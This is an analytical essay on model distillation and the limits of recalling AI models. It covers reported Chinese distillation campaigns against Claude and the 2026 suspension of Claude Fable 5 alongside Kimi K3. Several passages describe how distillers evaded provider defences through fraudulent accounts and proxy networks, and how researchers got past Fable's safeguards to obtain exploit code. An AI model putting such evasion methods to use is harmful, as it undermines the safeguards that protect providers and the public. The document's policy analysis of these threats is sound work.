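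This result is good for CTGT's customers and so for CTGT, but it is also plausible, since work on financial problems rarely touches on Tiananmen Square. More surprisingly, a student trained on its own outputs reached the same score as one trained on DeepSeek's. At least some of the improvement must therefore have come from practice on the right kind of problem rather than from knowledge transferred from the teacher. Distillation studies need this kind of control because without it they may overstate the teacher's contribution.

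A model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. Someone copying a closed model has to start from another base, so the copy probably won't inherit the original's quirks or good values in this way.

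Ability seems to spread more easily. Anthropic's September report says that a student distilled from a frontier model "can help achieve dangerous capabilities", including in biology and hacking, even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. According to the company, general reasoning drives performance on nearly every task, so a student that reasons better in one field will reason better in others.

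If this is right, it matters for recall because a provider could block every dangerous request and still help a copier towards a dangerous model by answering ordinary questions about maths and code.

Anthropic names no study to support this claim. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work. It found that safeguards on a frontier model's answers did not fully prevent other models from gaining harmful abilities by training on those answers. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, but it is unclear whether the company had this study in mind.

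The claim seems to conflict with the results of Gudibande and colleagues, whose imitation models improved only on the kinds of task they were trained on. I think both can be true. A student model can learn a habit such as checking its work in maths and apply it to biology, but it cannot gain facts about biology that neither its base model nor the collected answers contain. How far the ability spreads should therefore depend on the knowledge in the base model, and today's open-weight models contain much more than LLaMA did. It should also depend on whether the dangerous task mainly requires reasoning, as finding a flaw in a program largely does. Laboratory work depends more on specific knowledge and practical skill, so I would expect less spread there, though I'm not aware of a public experiment that compares the two.

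### Why safeguards stay behind

A student model can learn a closed model's refusals, because they are part of its answers, but the filters around the closed model are not. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models produced less toxic text than the original LLaMA, since the training data included ChatGPT's polite and cautious answers. That data covered a broad range of conversations, though. Someone who wants to copy only coding ability sends coding questions, gets few refusals, and will probably delete those because they don't help the student learn to code.

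Distillation copies ability more readily than safety because the teacher's reasoning appears in almost every exchange, while its refusals appear only in exchanges about forbidden things. If the teacher refuses one request in 10,000, a collection of 800,000 exchanges contains 80 refusals and 799,920 competent, helpful answers. Training on such data can also weaken any tendency to refuse that the student's base model already had.

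*A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) examines whether a developer could build a model whose abilities don't compress well unless a student model also learns the structure that keeps the original stable. The paper is purely theoretical, and nobody has shown that such a model would work at frontier scale.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) criticizes developers for having "in practice" released distilled models without proportionate protection. The lack of protection doesn't follow from distillation itself, since a copier can add its own safeguards.

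### How many answers a copier needs

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a student model's ability depends partly on how many outputs the copier can get and how much computing power it has. The experiments give a rough idea of the number of outputs.

| Experiment | What the student learned from | Main gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s1 | 1,000 reasoning traces | Competition maths |
| *SWE-smith* | About 5,000 agent runs | Repairing software |
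| *DistillGuard* | 10,000 answers | Little sign of any in maths |
| Alpaca | 52,000 short answers | Style and following instructions |
| R1 students | About 800,000 samples | Maths, science and programming |

The number of answers needed to copy a model is not fixed. A thousand well-chosen traces improved reasoning more than Alpaca's 52,000 short answers did, even allowing for the better base model trained on the traces.

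Money is a minor obstacle. If each trace is 5,000 tokens long and the teacher's owner charges $25 per million tokens, collecting 1,000 traces would cost $125, and collecting 800,000 would cost $100,000. That is a lot for a hobbyist, but the reported cost of training GPT-4 was $78 million.

A copier making about one request per second could collect 800,000 samples in about nine days. OpenAI took four days to notice and undo an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, even though the fault was obvious to millions of them. A provider that took two months to discover a subtler danger would be far too late to stop a collection of this size, unless it had already detected the copying. It also couldn't recall the saved answers, which the copier could reuse whenever someone published a better base model.

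These estimates assume that the copier gets full traces, as DeepSeek and the s1 team did. With only summaries, the copier would presumably need more samples or end up with a worse student model. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many more samples it would take.

Each agent run also takes many exchanges. If a run takes 40 steps and each step is a separate request, 5,000 successful runs take 200,000 exchanges, or 400,000 if half of all runs fail. So a campaign with hundreds of thousands of exchanges may have produced only a few thousand useful examples if it collected agent runs, or hundreds of thousands if it asked single questions.

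## Distillation campaigns reported by companies and governments

Researchers who study distillation usually work with between a thousand and a million of the teacher model's answers. American AI companies say Chinese competitors have collected far more from closed models, in breach of the companies' terms.

### OpenAI, DeepSeek and the first counts

The dispute began when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting reasoning traces, which OpenAI's API doesn't normally show. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither Sacks nor OpenAI published that evidence.

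OpenAI took its complaint to Congress on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reported that OpenAI had linked some of the accounts to DeepSeek employees.

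The same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy the reasoning of Google's Gemini in languages other than English. Google said its systems had recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world but named none. Later accounts have made this less clear. For example, Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) lists Google among the companies that had detected distillation by Chinese firms.

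On 23 February, Anthropic said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria and write inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the rewritten questions for training its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

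### The Alibaba letter and the September report

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee about a larger campaign. The Standard reports that, according to the letter, people affiliated with Alibaba used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

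In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them. One of the seven was Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI, which had co-written a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. The table gives all of Anthropic's counts, which are minimums. The daily averages are the counts divided by the number of days.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
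| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Not stated (February report) | 150,000 | |
| Moonshot | Not stated (February report) | 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | Not stated (February report) | 13 million | |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June (June letter) | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July (September report) | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
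| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba figures can't be added because both cover 1 May to 5 June. If the exchanges in the June letter were evenly spread over the 45 days it covers, about 6 million of them took place in April, and the combined total is about 157 million.

If the letter's count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its pace around the time Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later found earlier traffic that it had missed. If Anthropic missed that much, a provider deciding whether to recall a model could badly underestimate how much of the model's output copiers already have.

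### What the volumes amount to

DeepSeek trained R1's student models on about 800,000 samples. At the rate it was collecting exchanges from Claude in July, it could have gathered that many in less than a day. If an agent run takes 40 exchanges and half of all runs fail, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges could contain 1.9 million successful runs, nearly 400 times as many as *SWE-smith* used.

Many exchanges never become training examples. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June, and says Zhipu used most of them to clean up outputs it had already collected. Alibaba's staff also used Claude to build model-training software and research model design. Anthropic doesn't say whether its total for Alibaba excludes this work.

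Interconnects estimated from the February counts that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an open American model, used 20 billion tokens for the stage of training in which a model imitates example answers. Interconnects thought ten times as much would be reasonable, and concluded that the two companies had enough to improve their models meaningfully.

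On the same assumptions, Alibaba's exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. Much of this is probably repetition, because an agent typically sends its earlier steps back to the model with each new request. The total is also more than a developer could easily use for fine-tuning. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* puts the usual size of such a training set at around a million prompts with good answers. Alibaba presumably discarded most of what it collected or used it in other ways.

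The pace of the campaigns matters more for recall than their total size. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If a provider recalled a model after four days, about as long as OpenAI took with GPT-4o, a company copying it at that rate would have nearly 12 million exchanges.

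### Proxy services and resold transcripts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Chinese customers get access through proxy services, which open large numbers of accounts under false identities and pass requests through them. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. It mixed distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers, which made the distillers harder to spot.

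Most of this business serves people who are not building rival models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a market whose customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, some of whom pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. The proxy services can charge so little partly because they collect free credits meant for new customers and split one subscription among many people. They also sell logs of customers' requests and the model's answers, which Chinese developers buy for distillation. Uren expects the market to survive any restriction short of an outright ban because it is so lucrative.

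Some proxy services charge for a leading model but send requests to a cheaper one. A developer that buys their transcripts may be training on a weaker model's answers without knowing it.

According to Anthropic, the developer SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had got them from intermediaries such as third-party apps. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to collect users' exchanges with those models. That seems likely, though reselling access is also profitable in itself.

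Resold transcripts are a particular problem for recall because a developer that never queried a closed model can still buy its answers after the provider has withdrawn the model. The provider may not know that the seller exists.

Developers also used their own customers' requests to collect answers. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 Kimi users' requests to Anthropic, mostly to Claude Opus, and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers who used certain programming tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, but saved their sessions and later ran them through Claude.

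A distiller needs good questions as well as good answers, and Lambert says that finding the questions is now often the hardest part. Rerouting paying customers' requests solves this by providing a steady stream of realistic tasks, but it also exposes the customers' secrets to a foreign company. Anthropic says the requests it received through DeepSeek included working passwords for a Russian government database.

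Moonshot may also have forwarded requests for other reasons, for example because it was short of chips or wanted to give its customers better answers. The number of forwarded requests is therefore an upper limit on how much training data Moonshot got this way.

Anthropic also says that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu obtained at least some of Claude's reasoning traces, although Anthropic normally shows customers only summaries. If so, the data they collected is more like the full traces that DeepSeek used for the R1 students than like the summaries that OpenAI's students did worse with.

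### How Anthropic identified the copiers

Anthropic says it attributed each of the February campaigns "with high confidence" by comparing internet addresses, the technical details attached to requests, and the infrastructure behind the accounts. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched the dates on its public product roadmap. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms.

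If Anthropic describes these matches correctly, they are good evidence that employees of the named companies were involved, but weaker evidence of who ordered the work. Interconnects guessed that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges came from a small team that much of the company knew nothing about. That explanation is much harder to believe for DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July, when the company was also rerouting its customers.

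The traffic counts for each developer are less certain than the developers' identities, because several developers used the same proxy networks. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic had to sort the traffic by customer to get a figure for Alibaba, and it doesn't say how often it could do so reliably.

Outsiders can check very little of this. In its September report, Anthropic lists the web domains behind a network of fake dating apps so that other investigators can look for them, but it gives no such list for the distillation campaigns. Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which outsiders can test. Lambert calls this a side effect of training on Claude's answers. But a model's use of the name doesn't show how many answers the developer used or where they came from, and text written by Claude is also common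 on the web.

The companies making these accusations also have something to gain from them. Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models and supports US limits on chip exports to China. In February it argued that China's progress doesn't prove the limits ineffective, because it depended "in significant part" on American models. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that presents Google as both victim and hero.

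Still, the campaigns are unlikely to have been invented. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar accusations, each from its own records, and Chinese researchers have published work in which they trained models on American models' answers. Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate there was "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were doing this. She was far less sure how much it helped them.

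### The US government's advisory

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the accusations on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic's September report doesn't mention StepFun, so the agencies must have had other sources.

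The agencies name the models that each company supposedly copied, and their list for DeepSeek can't be right as it stands. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, the base model for R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 models came out after that. They include OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, both after the period in which the distillation supposedly took place.

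The agencies may have included later versions under the same names. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, which was still too early to have used GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5, but it could have used both by the time it released V3.2 in December 2025. If the agencies did include later versions, they got the end of the period wrong and grouped several models together, but they could still be right that DeepSeek copied all 12.

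The mistake makes the advisory poor evidence about how DeepSeek built R1, the model that started the dispute. The list also omits o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of late 2024, which would have been the obvious teacher for R1. DeepSeek could still have distilled GPT-4 or GPT-4o, since both were available before R1.

The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, so using it would not have been unauthorized distillation. The list also includes Claude Fable 5, which the agencies say Moonshot used to train Kimi K3, released in July 2026.

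### The Chinese replies

When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company said it had trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and had not deliberately included text generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

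This denial is plausible, but no one can verify it without the training data. Other developers have since produced strong reasoning models through reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek could have made R1 without OpenAI's traces. In written testimony to the House committee on China, Yusuf Mahmood nevertheless describes R1 as the product of a distillation attack, and cites a paper in which DeepSeek describes using external data. The term "external data" could cover almost anything a developer didn't write itself. DeepSeek's denial also doesn't cover the campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026.

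The Chinese government has given two answers that are somewhat at odds. In July 2026, after US officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the accusations as lacking "any actual evidence" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li reported this second response in the state newspaper *Global Times* and added that the agencies had provided no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

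The ministry is right that distillation is common, but its description of the technique doesn't address the American complaint, which concerns fraudulent accounts and broken terms of use. Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, reports that when US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment.

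The ministry also accuses Washington of a double standard, since American companies distil Chinese models. At least one, Thinking Machines, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Kimi K2.5 is an open model, and Sequoia points out that Thinking Machines was allowed to learn from it but would not have been allowed to learn from GPT or Claude.

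The charge of hypocrisy is stronger when it concerns enforcement. American academics and small developers have also worried about breaking these terms, and Interconnects says that no company had taken action against any of the smaller ones. Ars Technica called Google's talk of intellectual property theft "somewhat loaded", understandably, since American companies trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. But hypocrisy on the American side would not make the copies any less capable.

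### Whether distillation is the core of Chinese AI

The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement". But the size of a campaign is weak evidence of how much it helped. It suggests that the companies thought the answers were worth more than they cost, and at discounts of up to 90 per cent they cost little. Alibaba could consider a huge campaign good value even if it brought only a small improvement.

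Reuters looked for other evidence in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive request.

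In the documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through the economy, particularly in manufacturing, but does not tell companies to copy American models.

The people Reuters spoke to disagreed about how much distillation matters. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents aren't enough to settle this. The projects Reuters describes are small and public, and several aimed to train specialised models, whereas the agencies' claim is about secret campaigns to improve the best Chinese models.

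Most independent commentary supports the more modest view. Toner thinks distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She points out that it can speed up or replace only some stages of training, so a developer still needs algorithms, chips and other data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls data from frontier models a fantastic starting point for teaching a model to reason, but argues that Chinese developers would not slow down much without it.

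Lambert gives the most detailed reasons. Developers mainly use a teacher's answers early in fine-tuning, to show the student what good reasoning looks like. The student then goes through extensive reinforcement learning, where it has to learn from its own attempts. As developers put more of their effort into this later stage, copying accounts for a smaller share of the model's ability. Lambert also says, as the Apple researchers found, that the strongest teacher is not always the best one. He builds open models, so he benefits if distillation stays respectable, but his argument about reinforcement learning matches how developers describe their training.

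He also argues that Chinese developers used American models as graders on too small a scale to matter much. This claim fits the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported for DeepSeek in February better than the September report. According to that report, Zhipu and Xiaomi also had Claude judge answers, as part of much larger operations.

American officials are not entirely clear about what distillation achieves. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said distillation let foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If these models only appear to match, they are a worse substitute for a recalled model than their benchmark scores suggest.

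For recall, though, a student's average ability matters less than whether it has the dangerous skill. Lambert thinks distillation probably helps most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, because a first set of good examples is then hard to get any other way. This would be the situation if a provider recalled a model because of a new and dangerous skill. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu collected solutions to hacking exercises from another American company's best model and had Claude grade them. Anthropic doesn't say how much this improved GLM-5.3's hacking ability.

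Cutting off access would probably affect some companies more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access for good would be a temporary setback for some developers. It expects independent developers to suffer most, because big technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data. This doesn't fit well with Anthropic's figures, in which Alibaba, one of China's biggest technology companies, ran by far the largest campaign.

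## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the release of Kimi K3

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its best public model, Claude Fable 5, for every customer. This is the nearest thing so far to a real test of recall, partly because the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3 about a month later. K3 scored nearly as well as Fable, and Moonshot then published K3's weights. US officials say Moonshot had used Fable to train K3.

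| Date in 2026 | Event | Days of public access to Fable 5 so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 0 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends it for everyone | 3 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | 3 |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 | 18 |
| 22 July | The White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable | 24 |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights | 29 |

### An order about foreigners

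Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards so that anyone could use it, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as requests came in, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

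Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, including Claude Opus 4.8, which also answers requests that Fable's filters block. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, users got the previous version back, but Fable's customers had to switch to a different model. Some might have gone to OpenAI, but Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

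The suspension covered Anthropic's own services and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Ending access through these partners seems to have caused no difficulty.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. If these results are correct, withdrawing Fable did not prevent anyone from getting this particular ability.

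Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back on sale. The government may also have worried more broadly that a bypass exposing something harmless could be a step towards one exposing something dangerous, since only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using a model with Mythos's hacking ability. This is a guess about the government's reasoning, because Anthropic said the order gave no details of the national security concern.

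Before Fable returned, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models, faster warnings about newly found bypasses, and computing power for their own tests. It mentioned no change to the model itself, so customers apparently got the same weights back with a stricter filter.

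The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos on 26 June, after two weeks without it. The government had the least reason to shut out these defenders, and many of them could have kept their access if there had been a working nationality check.

### How close K3 came

Moonshot launched K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July and said it performed "competitively" with Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The company also acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

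The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) scored K3 at 57 on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, compared with 60 for Fable and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had scored 51, so K3 cut the gap between Fable and the best open-weight model from nine points to three. K3 also scored about the same as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had never withdrawn. The testers let another model answer when Fable's filters blocked a question, so Fable's score may slightly understate its ability without the filters.

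Results on other tests varied. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports ratings of 1543 for K3 and 1574 for Fable on long office tasks with outputs such as spreadsheets. If these ratings work as they do in chess, judges would prefer Fable's work about 54 per cent of the time. On a different set of agent tasks, Fable led by 92 points, which by the same conversion is about 63 per cent. In blind comparisons of web-page code, developers preferred K3 to Fable and every other leading American model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

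Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind the best closed ones, and he expected it to do somewhat worse in practice than on benchmarks. Moonshot had run its own tests at the highest effort setting, which makes a model look better than it does in everyday use.

The suspension was over hacking, and K3's hacking ability is much less clear. One security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes found K3 worse than Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, on most of his own tests. On another person's private benchmark, it scored near GPT-5.5. These are early results from people with limited access, but none suggests that K3 could do what Mythos could.

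Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as promised. Willison (2026) noted that day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the file was 1.56 terabytes and that seven companies were already selling access to the model. The licence requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, which gives the company some legal power over large hosts.

Few people can run K3 at home. Max Weinbach, who had tried the model, told Morningstar that running it well takes a rack of Nvidia's newer chips, which costs $4 million to $6 million. Most users will therefore rent it from a host, and governments can pressure the hosts in their own countries.

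### The accusation

Quartz (2026) reported that on 21 July US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that the government could sanction foreign models built by stealing from American companies. The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built a "sophisticated internal platform" for distillation that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation.

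K3's own output provides some evidence. For *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked leading models which company's AI had produced each text. The best judges named the right company for 98 per cent of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but usually mistook K3's writing for Claude's. One early user had found that K3 called itself Claude about one time in ten. Another had reported that K3, like Claude, rated an AI bubble as less likely to burst when the question involved investing in Anthropic.

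Moonshot therefore probably trained K3 on a good deal of text from Claude. But Opus is also a Claude model, and Moonshot had been collecting Claude's answers since well before Fable came out. None of these tests can distinguish a model trained on Fable's answers from one trained on Opus's.

### Whether Moonshot had time

The dates are the best reason to doubt that Fable contributed much to K3. Moonshot could have had access to Fable for about 18 days before it launched K3, three before the suspension and 15 after it. Mowshowitz relays reports that K3's training data end in early 2026. Moonshot had therefore probably built most of the base model before Fable was released, and could have used Fable's answers only in the later stages of training.

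Moonshot could have collected the answers quickly. It averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day with Claude between May and July. If it had moved half of them to Fable immediately, roughly as MiniMax did with an earlier Claude release, it would have had 375,000 exchanges before the suspension and another 1.9 million by the time it launched K3. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to distill R1 into smaller models.

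Training on them could have been quick as well. K3 uses about 50 billion of its parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter used. One pass over 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, would take

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²¹ operations

An H100 chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 1,000 of them would finish in under an hour. At a tenth of that rate, they would take less than nine hours.

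The reinforcement learning and testing that normally follow take longer, and two weeks is very little time for them. Answers saved before the suspension would have been more useful, because Moonshot could have used them for almost five weeks. The suspension stopped anyone from collecting more answers for 19 days, about half the time between Fable's release and K3's launch.

So Fable can hardly be the main source of K3's ability, although it could have provided a late improvement. Even people who suspected distillation thought its role was limited. Lambert wrote in Interconnects, before Kratsios made his accusation, that unauthorized distillation from American models had made at most a relatively small contribution. Mowshowitz thought distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly explained part of K3's ability but nowhere near all of it.

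Mowshowitz also quotes Gavin Leech's guess that 15 per cent of K3's unusually large benchmark gains came from distilling Claude. Leech attributed nearly half of that share to having leading models judge K3's answers and keeping only the good ones. K3 scored 13 points more on the Intelligence Index than its predecessor, K2.6. If 15 per cent of that increase came from Claude, K3 would have scored about 55 without distillation, still well ahead of GLM-5.2. Leech's guess would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion that a strong open-weight model was coming anyway.

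### Two American accounts

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI supports Kratsios. The agencies write that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. They don't give the number of exchanges or the dates of the collection, and they provide no evidence that outsiders could check.

In its own report, published the same month, Anthropic describes Moonshot's campaign differently. It says the Chinese campaigns it had found since February targeted its Opus-class models. The vast majority of the customer requests that Moonshot secretly forwarded went to Opus. Anthropic says only one distillation case in the report involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. The only case study that describes an attempt to distill Fable concerns Zhipu, which wanted the model's hacking skills and gave up because the safeguards kept spoiling the results.

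One way to reconcile the two accounts is that Moonshot may have sent Fable only a small share of its requests. One per cent of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot would be 230,000, which an intelligence agency could fairly call significant. But Anthropic would then have been wrong to count only one case, unless the case it counted was Moonshot's and not Zhipu's.

Moonshot may also have bought transcripts from a reseller, or used accounts that Anthropic never connected with it. In either case, Anthropic's records wouldn't show Moonshot as the buyer. Kratsios mentioned an internal platform, which suggests that the government had information from inside Moonshot. That information could reveal purchases of this kind.

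Or the agencies may be wrong about Fable, since the dates in their list for DeepSeek don't fit either. Someone who knew that Moonshot had distilled Claude, and that Fable was the best Claude model when K3 came out, could easily have assumed that Moonshot had distilled Fable.

Proof that a rival had copied Fable would have strengthened Anthropic's case for tougher action against Chinese developers. But Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation when it launched Fable, and would have been reluctant to announce that they had failed. Its records could probably settle part of the question of whether Fable was copied. Anthropic requires customers' data from Fable to be kept for 30 days, so when Kratsios made his accusation, it should still have had everything since 1 July. Exchanges from Fable's first three days might have been gone by 12 July, unless Anthropic had already flagged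 them. The September report gives no separate count for Fable.

### If the withdrawal had been permanent

If the government had never lifted its order, Moonshot would still have had any answers it saved in the first three days. K3 would probably have come out anyway, perhaps a little weaker. On 27 July, 45 days after the suspension, anyone with the hardware could have downloaded a model within a few points of Fable. A recall would have delayed this very little, whether or not the accusation is right. If it is right, part of Fable's ability is now in a model that nobody can withdraw; otherwise, Moonshot came that close without Fable's help.

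This applies to general ability, but a permanent withdrawal would probably have kept Mythos-level hacking ability out of reach for longer, since K3 fell well short of it in early tests. But Fable's safeguards were already meant to withhold that hacking ability from the public, so most of the benefit would have come from withdrawing Mythos, which only trusted defenders had.

The suspension was too short to show how people would respond to a recall they expected to last. Anthropic said on the first day that it was trying to restore access, so customers who believed this had little reason to rebuild their products around another model. People copying the model through its outputs could also wait for access to return. There is no evidence on whether the suspension made thieves more interested in the weights, which stayed with Anthropic throughout.

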